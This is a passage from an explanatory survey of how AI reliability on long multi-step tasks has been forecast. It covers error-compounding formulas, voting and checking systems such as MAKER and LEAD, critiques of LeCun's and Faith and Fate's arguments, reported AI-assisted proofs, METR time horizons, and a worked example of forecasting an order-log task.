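A forecast from short tasks can also be far too optimistic. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied eight tasks, including addition, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi, and reported that the pⁿ formula fits the results poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up as a task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold.

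Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can go wrong. For q = 2, it gives an accuracy of 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)) on a task of length c. The table compares this with the compounding formula, with both set to give 50% accuracy at length 100.

| Task length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
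| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

If errors accumulate like this, short tests are almost useless for predicting the number of steps at which the success rate falls to 50%. A forecaster who measured 99.998% success at length 25 and assumed independent errors would predict about 870,000 steps, when the actual number is 100.

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on about 200,000 prompts, and their formula fitted most of the results well. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model used different methods at different lengths, but it worked when the prompt prescribed one method. The good fit does not establish the mechanism, because a version that assumes the inaccuracies are unrelated fitted about as well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, concludes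 that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with length.

### What correction does to the arithmetic

A system that can correct errors can make a mistake and still complete the procedure. Suppose three copies of a model carry out each step, each with an independent 1% chance of error, and the system takes the majority answer. Even if wrong copies always agree with each other, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 0.004% with one copy to 74% with three and 99% with five.

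The copies have to vote after every step. If each copy ran all 1,000 steps before the vote, nearly every run would contain an error, so correct runs would rarely form a majority.

A checker can have a similar effect. If it catches 90% of errors and the model redoes those steps, a 1% error rate per step falls to about 0.1%, and the number of steps the model can complete with a 50% chance of success rises from 69 to nearly 690. This again assumes the model is no more likely to fail on the second attempt than on the first.

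### A million moves without an error

The most dramatic demonstration of voting is MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab. In November 2025, it completed all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without a mistake (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). Reasoning models had failed at around eight disks when they had to write the whole solution. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering.

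For each move, the system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. If a model errs with probability ε and there is only one possible wrong answer, the wrong answer wins the vote with probability ε³/(ε³ + (1 − ε)³). Meyerson and colleagues measured an error rate of roughly one in a thousand, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run. Requiring a lead of only two votes would lower that chance to 35%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer procedure needs only a few more votes per step.

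The designers supplied most of what the model would otherwise have had to work out or remember:

- The prompt contained the strategy, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that does not involve it.
- Each call to the model covered a single move. The model saw only the rules, the previous move and the current position.
- A program passed the new position from one call to the next.
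- The program discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens, broke the required format or did not include every disk exactly once.
- The designers estimated error rates on sample moves with known answers, then chose the model and the number of votes.

The model only had to apply a fixed rule to three short lists of numbers. The result is strong evidence that voting can make simple steps extremely reliable, but it provides little evidence about tasks where it is hard to find the right steps. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the model split up multiplication problems itself. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

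### When votes repeat the same mistake

Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. An average error rate of 1% could mean a 1% risk at every step, which a majority vote among three copies reduces to 0.03%. It could also mean that the model always fails on a particular 1% of steps and never on the rest. All the copies would then make the same mistakes, and adding more votes wouldn't help.

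A mild version of this problem appeared in MAKER. In an early test on 10,000 sample moves, no move was wrong in both of two separate attempts. But in the full run, one move took 18 votes to settle. A test of 10,000 moves can easily miss a problem that occurs once in a million. At that move, one peg held a stack listed from bottom to top as 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, and in the published examples of wrong answers, the model mistook 14 for the top disk.

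Other puzzles have more of these hard steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. The prompt contained the strategy, and the models made one move per call, as in MAKER. They made almost no errors on most moves, but on larger puzzles they got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Extra votes make errors on those moves more likely. If a model is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority is right 35% of the time with three votes and 32% with five.

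Many of the errors came from copying. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave a checker out of a long row of the same color, and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Small transformers also have difficulty copying strings with many repeats. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that giving each checker its own label might help, but they did not test this. Different models had trouble with different moves, so a vote among several models might work better than a vote among copies of one.

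Their own solution, LEAD, uses the fact that a hard move can become easier if the model starts a little earlier. On one puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD works as follows:

1. The system asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree.
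2. If they disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it.
3. The system discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made.
4. Each remaining sequence counts as a vote on the disputed move, and the system continues until one answer leads by three votes.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved at its low reasoning setting.

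| Checkers per side | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With ordinary voting, the model solved nearly all the 288-move puzzles but none of the 255-move ones. The number of steps therefore predicted success poorly, because success depended on whether a puzzle contained a move the model usually got wrong.

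LEAD can also fail if all the initial answers share the same mistake, because it then accepts the move without looking ahead. This happened so often with 17 checkers that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial answers from 17 to 70. Each solution then took about 44 million tokens, compared with 2 million for ordinary voting.

### Carrying numbers through 196 tool calls

In MAKER and LEAD, a program stores the current position and decides when to call the model. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model manage a long procedure itself. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had to compute MD5, a standard 128-bit fingerprint of a message, which takes 64 rounds of arithmetic on four large numbers. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy the right numbers into each one.

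The success rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. In 105 sessions with one hosting provider, the model produced a fingerprint in 34, and 21 of those were correct. The other 71 sessions gave no fingerprint because the model looped or stopped early, or because the researchers aborted the run during development. The model therefore succeeded in 62% of completed runs but only 20% of all sessions. Under the compounding formula, these rates give half-success horizons of about 280 and 84 calls. The right horizon for this setup is probably between the two, since aborted development runs are not model failures. With a second provider, only two runs finished, and both gave wrong answers.

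Keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context made runs much more reliable. Without it, they usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls. But in the running-sum task, hiding earlier turns helped, so whether to keep the history depends on the task.

The errors were again spread unevenly. In seven of the failed runs, the model skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent.

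Pai and Xian also replaced the arithmetic tools with copies of the same model, which computed each operation three times and took a majority vote. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors but did not correct the model managing the procedure. Most of the remaining failures began when that model copied a wrong number or skipped a call. Runs with one of these mistakes failed even when they replaced every wrong arithmetic result with the correct one.

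## How have forecasts drawn from these results fared?

Forecasts that language models would run into hard limits have held up fairly well for a single forward pass, but badly for systems that reason in writing, search and check their results. By late 2026 such systems had proved the Riemann hypothesis, although the best models still made occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Optimistic forecasts based on Turing completeness came closer to the right conclusion, but Turing completeness does not justify it.

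### Hard limits for scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a language model's error on ordinary text falls as its size, training data and computing power grow. In 2022 Delétang and colleagues wrote that their results "might imply hard limits for scaling laws". Their evidence came from small networks, each trained on short strings to do one task. In the main experiments, the networks answered in a single pass.

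The researchers hedged the suggestion heavily. They noted that a network's failure showed only that they had not found weights that worked. They also contrasted the failures with the complex patterns that transformers can learn at lengths seen in training.

Forecasting how language models will generalize from these experiments requires assuming that transformers lack something that scale cannot supply. Delétang and colleagues thought they lacked a memory that can grow with the input. Later evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Parity needs only one bit of memory, so the lack of a growing memory wouldn't explain why transformers fail at it. String reversal does need a growing memory, but Ruoss and colleagues raised the transformer's score from 62.3% to 95.1% by changing only the position encodings.

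The prediction about size has held where researchers have tested it. On problems with 256 moves in Wang and colleagues' boxes task, models with up to 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing when answering in a single pass. There are few comparable tests of the largest models.

Developers, however, moved beyond a single pass by having models write out their reasoning. This gives a model a memory that grows, because it can reread what it has written. The results also gave little reason to doubt the scaling laws. Ordinary text hardly ever depends on the parity of 500 bits, so a model's average error can keep falling as the scaling laws predict while it still fails that task.

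### LeCun's diverging errors

In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that language models are doomed because they generate text one token at a time. According to his slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, if each token has a probability e of taking the answer "outside of the set of correct answers", an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. "This diverges exponentially", LeCun wrote. He granted that training can reduce e, but held that a real solution would need models that do not generate text token by token.

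LeCun's forecast rests on algebra, not an experiment. His slide states one assumption, "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Quoting only the word "doomed" omits this condition.

Even if errors are independent, the exponential decay in accuracy is slight when the per-token error rate e is small enough for the length of the answer. With one fatal error per ten million tokens, an answer of 100,000 tokens would still be right 99% of the time.

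The more important assumption is that errors are final. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra but leaves open whether real systems behave that way. Suppose a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54, then corrects this to 56. A comment on the post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* argues that such corrections refute the error-compounding claim, because the chance of a wrong answer rises and then falls.

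LeCun could reply that a mistake the model later repairs never took it out of the set of correct answers, because a correct answer was still reachable. That saves the formula but changes e from the rate of all mistakes to the rate of mistakes that are never repaired. We cannot determine by algebra whether that rate is one in a thousand tokens or one in a trillion.

LeCun's argument failed as a forecast about practical systems. MAKER, Cognizant's voting system, completed more than a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi with a small model that generates text one token at a time. LeCun was right that errors in long unaided runs are a serious problem. Dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not always favor the models, either. Sinha and colleagues found that some models made more errors after seeing their own earlier ones.

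### *Faith and Fate*

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, backed a similar argument with experiments. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks:

- multiplying numbers of up to five digits
- solving logic puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and what pet they keep
- choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum, without choosing two neighbours

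Without special training, ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 59% of the time. Accuracy fell to almost zero on larger problems of all three kinds.

Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out its working did not help with the larger problems, and neither did training it far beyond the point where its accuracy had levelled off, which cost $90,000 in all.

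They explained this by pattern matching, in which the model matches pieces of a calculation to ones in its training data instead of applying a general method. The pieces behind correct answers had appeared in training more often than the pieces behind wrong ones. This is only a correlation, and common pieces may also be easier, for example because they involve no carry. Stronger evidence comes from products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data, where 82.3% of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one error.

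The paper's introduction suggests that transformers may be "inherently limited" on complex tasks when used "out-of-the-box", which does not rule out success by systems that add tools or checks. Later the paper makes a stronger claim, that token-by-token generation is a fundamental problem that asking for step-by-step solutions cannot fix.

Its theory also allows for more optimism than its conclusion does. Suppose a model on the right track makes an error with probability ε at each step, and a model on the wrong track gets back to the right result with probability at most c. If sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then

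sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁).

As n grows, this upper bound approaches c/(c + ε). The table gives its value for an error rate of 1% per step.

| Chance of recovery at each step | Highest possible accuracy on very long tasks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% |

Near-certain failure therefore follows only if recovery is much rarer than error. Dziri and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable, because a model that applies the next step to a wrong number can reach the right result only by luck. But a system that rereads its work can find the wrong number and correct it. Its recovery rate may be far higher than its error rate, in which case the same inequality is consistent with high accuracy at any length.

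There seem to be no published results for the leading models of 2026 on the same three tasks. Other training methods have since done better on multiplication. Lee and colleagues extended a small transformer's multiplication from five-digit to nine-digit numbers by training it on its own filtered answers, so the earlier failure was partly due to the training method.

The claim about step-by-step solutions has held up worst. It was accurate for the prompting and fine-tuning of 2023, but later reasoning models work differently. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could sum more than 2,000 numbers in one answer if it reasoned in writing, while large models that answered directly could sum six at most. Dziri and colleagues recommended using transformers for short chains of steps, which now looks far too cautious. They also recommended adding planning modules and methods that repeatedly improve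 a draft, which is close to what developers went on to do.

### From Turing completeness to general reasoning

Proofs that a transformer writing intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine show that some setting of the weights can do this. They don't show that training will find that setting, so they don't support the very optimistic forecast that, if reasoning is a form of computation, a large enough transformer should learn to reason.

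The weak point is the move from "can" to "should learn to". Delétang and colleagues objected that the early proofs rely on unlimited steps and unlimited precision, and that training may never find the right weights even if they exist. Their own experiments include a good counterexample. Theorists had argued in 1994 that recurrent networks are Turing complete too, but the plain recurrent network solved only the regular tasks. If an architecture can have this property and still fail to reverse a string, the property is a poor guide to what training will produce. (The networks in the experiment had limited steps and precision, so the theorem did not apply to them, which is also true of any network that someone can actually run.)

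Later proofs need less precision, which weakens the first objection. The second still holds, except for idealized learners like the one Kraus and colleagues studied.

The optimistic argument's conclusion has held up better than its reasoning. As the theory suggested, writing out steps was the way to overcome the limits of a single pass. But simulating a Turing machine, the one skill that the theorem covers directly, remained difficult. In the 2026 tests by Lima and colleagues, even the best model had made a mistake by 60 transitions in more than three quarters of its runs. A forecaster who knew only that result would hardly have predicted what AI systems did in mathematics a few months later.

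### Two famous problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents proved that it can, in a fluid subject to a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 agents produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started work. Translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, took another 17 hours.

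People steered the search. They asked some groups of agents to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others.

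The agents also had human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine an infinite series of smooth solutions into one that breaks down, but the outside force it required was not smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, removing that flaw was the remaining hurdle. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was doing similar work with AI, appeared to suggest that OpenAI may have benefited from his work. OpenAI denies having seen it.

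On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the work took about six weeks and that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea.

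Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon, even among people with no stake in theories about transformers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone suggested to Aaronson that a proof was several years away.

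### What reasoning, search and checking contributed

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes, so the limits on a single pass did not apply to their work as a whole.

A search can succeed even if most attempts fail, whereas LeCun's formula requires every step to succeed. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. OpenAI's agents exchanged ideas, so their attempts were not independent, but they still needed only one to succeed. A failed attempt can also be useful. Anthropic reports that an earlier failed attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis led to a new partial result.

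A search like this is useful only if someone can recognize the successful attempt, and proof checking makes that possible. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. If the kernel rejects a step, the model can try again. Without correction, an even chance of writing 17.4 million correct lines would require an error rate of about one in 25 million lines. With a checker, the model can make many more errors, provided it eventually repairs them.

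Computer checking mattered especially for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because people could not have checked it by reading. A prose version is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge's earlier figure of 250,000 was a joke. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. But Lean's own checker and four independently written ones accepted the proof within two days. Volunteers also confirmed by hand that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which no checker can do.

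Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, concludes that the result may not carry over to other fields. Marcus stresses that Alpöge guided the work extensively and that it depended on Lean and its large library of existing mathematics, and adds that formal checking is hard to obtain in medicine or business.

The point about checking is strong, but it fits the Riemann proof better than the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI describes the Lean work as a separate stage that began after the agents had reached their solution. If that account is complete, the agents kept an extremely long investigation on track mainly by writing out arguments, running code and reading one another's messages. OpenAI reports no trial with fewer agents or without one of these aids, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

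The two proofs refute the broader forecast that unreliable steps would keep AI systems from completing very long and exact reasoning, which people might draw from the experiments on longer strings. They are consistent with the experiments themselves and with the theorems about fixed-depth circuits, because finding a proof does not require a model to carry out millions of consecutive steps without a mistake. The Lean version of the Riemann proof consists of around 819,000 separate theorems and lemmas.

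### Easy questions, sixteen times

The sceptics' concern about reliability remains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times without tools, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a family, four for each variant.

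The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On the stricter measure, which requires 16 correct answers in a row, they averaged 85.8%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been only 52% to 72%, so the errors must cluster on particular questions, much as the voting systems had trouble with particular moves.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from a panel had already got wrong, so these error rates do not apply to easy questions in general. On the original question in each family, individual people were right 90.8% of the time. Each person answered only once, so there is no human figure for consistency.

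Most of the errors also had little to do with formal languages. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The exam includes some questions on following symbolic rules and tracking positions, but its overall score is weak evidence for or against forecasts about algorithmic generalization.

### Everyday work at Epoch AI

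The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that has no formal checker. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks that the staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

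In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models had met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 did considerably better than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are close together at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

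Those weaknesses differ from the ones that the sceptical forecasts described, which were losing track of a state and letting small errors build up. A model that settles for its first attempt has stopped too early, perhaps because it gets no signal that the work is not good enough, such as the error Lean reports when a proof has a gap. Epoch's results fit Marcus's view that AI does better where checking is easy, but they do not establish it, since the tasks differ from mathematics in many other ways and come from a single organization.

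These results also do not rule out optimistic forecasts. When the Epoch researcher Anson Ho first tried to automate his own job, the AI failed every task. Ho predicted that by the end of the decade, AI would no longer fail all of them.

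## How could one forecast a specific multi-step task?

Suppose a shop wants a language model to read a 500-entry order log and report the order's current status. A forecaster can work out what rule the task requires, ask how the model will apply it, and then measure how often the model makes mistakes. The forecaster can also extrapolate from trends in the abilities of whole AI systems, and the two methods can give very different answers.

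### The order as an automaton

The automaton that tracks the status in this log has three states: *packed*, *on hold* and *shipped*. A log entry that sets the status moves the automaton to the matching state, whatever state it was in before. Other entries, such as a note or a new phone number, leave the state unchanged.

This is a flip-flop task with three values instead of two. No program in C-RASP, the counting language, can solve it, so the theory predicts that a model answering in one pass will extrapolate poorly to longer logs. It does not predict how often the model will fail at 500 entries. If the last status entry is always close to the end, a model can answer correctly by looking only at nearby entries, so the test should include logs that end in hundreds of notes.

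The prediction depends on how the shop keeps its log. One part of the task is checking whether an order has a certain mark, such as a hold.

| How the log works | How to find the answer | Prediction for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| The mark is permanent | Check whether the log contains it at all | Extrapolates |
| Staff can place a hold only if there is none, and release it only if there is one | Subtract releases from holds | Extrapolates |
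| Staff can place or release a hold at any time, even if nothing changes | Find the last such entry | Extrapolates poorly |
| One button switches the hold on and off | Decide whether the number of presses is odd | Fails |

In the second kind of log, "hold, release, hold" always means the order is on hold. In the third kind, "hold, hold, release" has the same number of holds and releases but means the order is not on hold. The last row is parity.

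### A test on plans

These four cases come from a study of a more practical task. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, asked when a transformer can learn to check plans longer than any it trained on. The model is given a starting situation, a list of actions and a goal. It has to check whether each action is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan reaches the goal. Both checks depend on the current state, as with the order.

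Longer plans often involve more objects, which C-RASP cannot handle because it assumes a fixed alphabet. Sarrof and colleagues therefore added an operation that checks whether any two object names match. They proved that the extended language has a program for checking plans if actions never undo anything, or if every action always changes everything it is supposed to change. In either case, an idealized learner would generalize to longer plans with more objects. Without these restrictions, some planning problems contain flip-flop. If an action's effect can also depend on the current state, some contain parity.

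The predictions were tested by training transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on plans of 11 to 100 actions and evaluating them on plans of 101 to 200 actions.

| Planning problem | Version | Prediction | Accuracy on longer plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot carries balls between rooms | Every action changes everything it lists | Extrapolates | High |
| A robot carries balls between rooms | Actions never undo anything | Extrapolates | High |
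| Coloured balls go into and out of bags | A colour can go in only if absent, and out only if present | Extrapolates | High |
| Coloured balls go into and out of bags | Pointless additions and removals are allowed | Fails | Fell as plans got longer |
| Pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on a 5 × 5 grid | A separate action for every combination of lights | Extrapolates | Perfect |
| Pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on a 5 × 5 grid | One action per light | Fails | No better than chance |

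The two versions of the lights puzzle describe the same game. In the version that worked, pressing a corner light became eight actions, one for each on-off combination of that light and its two neighbours. The model had many more actions to learn, but the plan recorded what each press changed, so the model could check the plan by counting. The shop could do the same by logging "on hold → packed" instead of "packed". Writing such an entry requires knowing the current status, which is easy for order software but would be a burden for a model that keeps its own log.

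The study also fills a gap in the evidence for C-RASP. Earlier successes came from models trained with feedback at every symbol, whereas these models were trained without labels for the intermediate states and produced only one answer at the end. However, Sarrof and colleagues seem to have used the longer plans to select the best version of each model, which makes success more likely. The theory also doesn't cover rotary encodings, which many language models use, and it applies only to checking plans, not to making them.

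Many planning problems are of the favourable kind. In one track of a 2023 planning competition, 70% of the domains came with generators that produce only problems in which every action changes everything listed in its effects.

### From a clean test to a bound

All of this assumes the model answers in a single pass. If it instead writes the status after each entry, each step is easy as long as it can find the next entry. Outsiders can rarely find out whether a model was trained on records this long, so a forecaster has to measure how reliably it finds the next entry.

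If the model makes no errors in 3,000 independent steps, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.1%. With an error rate of ε, the chance of N steps without an error is (1 − ε)^N. The bound is the ε that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/N when ε is small, since ln(0.05) is about −3. If the error rate is no higher than 0.1% and errors are independent, the chance of an error-free record of 500 entries is at least 0.999^500, or about 61%.

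The model may be much better than that, but the test is too small to show it. A single error in the 3,000 steps would have lowered the bound from 61% to 45%. The table shows how large an error-free test must be to support stronger claims.

| Guaranteed chance of an error-free record | Steps needed | Complete 500-entry logs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 3,000 | 6 |
| 90% | About 14,200 | 29 |
| 99% | About 149,000 | 299 |

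Complete logs are a better test than shorter ones, because Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy can fall over the course of a task. Sixty logs of 50 entries contain as many steps as six complete logs, but they cannot be used to detect errors that begin only after entry 50. Six complete logs without an error also support the 61% figure even if errors within a log are related, because the forecaster can count each log as one trial, and 0.61^6 is about 5%.

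In either case, the test logs have to resemble the ones the model will process in use. If the shop later introduces a new kind of entry, the bound no longer applies.

### Clusters, checks, votes and a program

Even if the model's error rate is 0.1% per step, the chance of an error-free record depends on how the errors are distributed and what the shop does about them.

| Situation | Chance of an error-free 500-entry record |
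|---|---|
| Independent errors | 61% |
| Errors come in bursts of five | 90% |
| A checker catches 90% of errors and the model redoes those steps | 95% |
| Three copies vote after every entry, with independent errors | Over 99.8% |
| Three copies vote, but half of each copy's errors are shared by all three | 78% |

Errors that come in bursts spoil fewer records than the same number of errors spread out. But if all the errors fall on one rare kind of entry, such as a partial return, every order with a partial return will have an error in its record, and voting will not help.

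The shop may not need an error-free record, though, because it asked for the current status, and each new status entry overwrites any earlier mistake. If one entry in ten sets the status and errors are independent, the final status is right about 99% of the time, even though 39% of the records contain an error somewhere. Overwriting therefore limits the effect of errors when the model writes out its steps, although it makes the task hard in a single pass. With the on-off button, only another mistake can cancel a mistake, and the final answer is right just 68% of the time.

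A short program avoids most of these difficulties. It reads through the log and replaces the stored status at each status entry. If the model writes a correct program 98% of the time, the system is right about 98% of the time, whether the log has 500 entries or 500,000, and a few test logs would expose most of the faulty programs. If the log is free text, the model still has to read each entry, because a program cannot easily determine whether "they want it sent back" changes the status.

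### Forecasting from trends

The other approach starts from what AI systems have already achieved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert rather than by the number of steps or the time the AI spends. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks, has the AI attempt them too, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

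The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The AI has tools and can work over many steps, so the measure covers the whole system, including the tools.

The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It has since grown faster. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In January, Cotra had forecast that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. According to figures from The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person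 about a work week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

The individual estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

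Success on long tasks is also harder to verify. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

Errors in the human completion times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for such errors. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, although a systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

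A business would probably want more than an even chance of success. METR also reports 80% horizons, which in the original study were about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Under the bound for clean tests, it takes about 300 successes in a row to establish a 99% success rate.

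### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between these horizons. In his model, an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long the task would take a human. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), so h works like a half-life. The 80% horizon should then be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it.

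For GPT-5, this constant-hazard model can be compared with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through its two reported horizons.

| | Constant hazard | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 99% success | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Task length at 80% success | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Task length at 50% success | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Chance of success on an 18-hour task | 0.4% | 16% |

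GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard implies, but this is only mild evidence against Ord's model. METR (2026) acknowledges that a curve with two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the data separately, so the 80% horizon partly reflects the curve's shape.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, provides better evidence by reanalyzing results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. With a constant hazard and GPT-5's half-life, the failure rate would rise from 1% to 14% over that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the human time. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold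 increases.

METR's results for individual tasks also conflict with a single hazard rate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If all these tasks carried the same risk of failure per minute, all six runs would have the same outcome on at most about 7% of them.

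The likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On a mixture of easy and hard tasks, average success falls quickly at first, as the hard ones fail, and then more slowly. A constant hazard might still describe one uniform procedure, such as updating an order's status, but one would have to test that on the procedure itself.

### What each method misses

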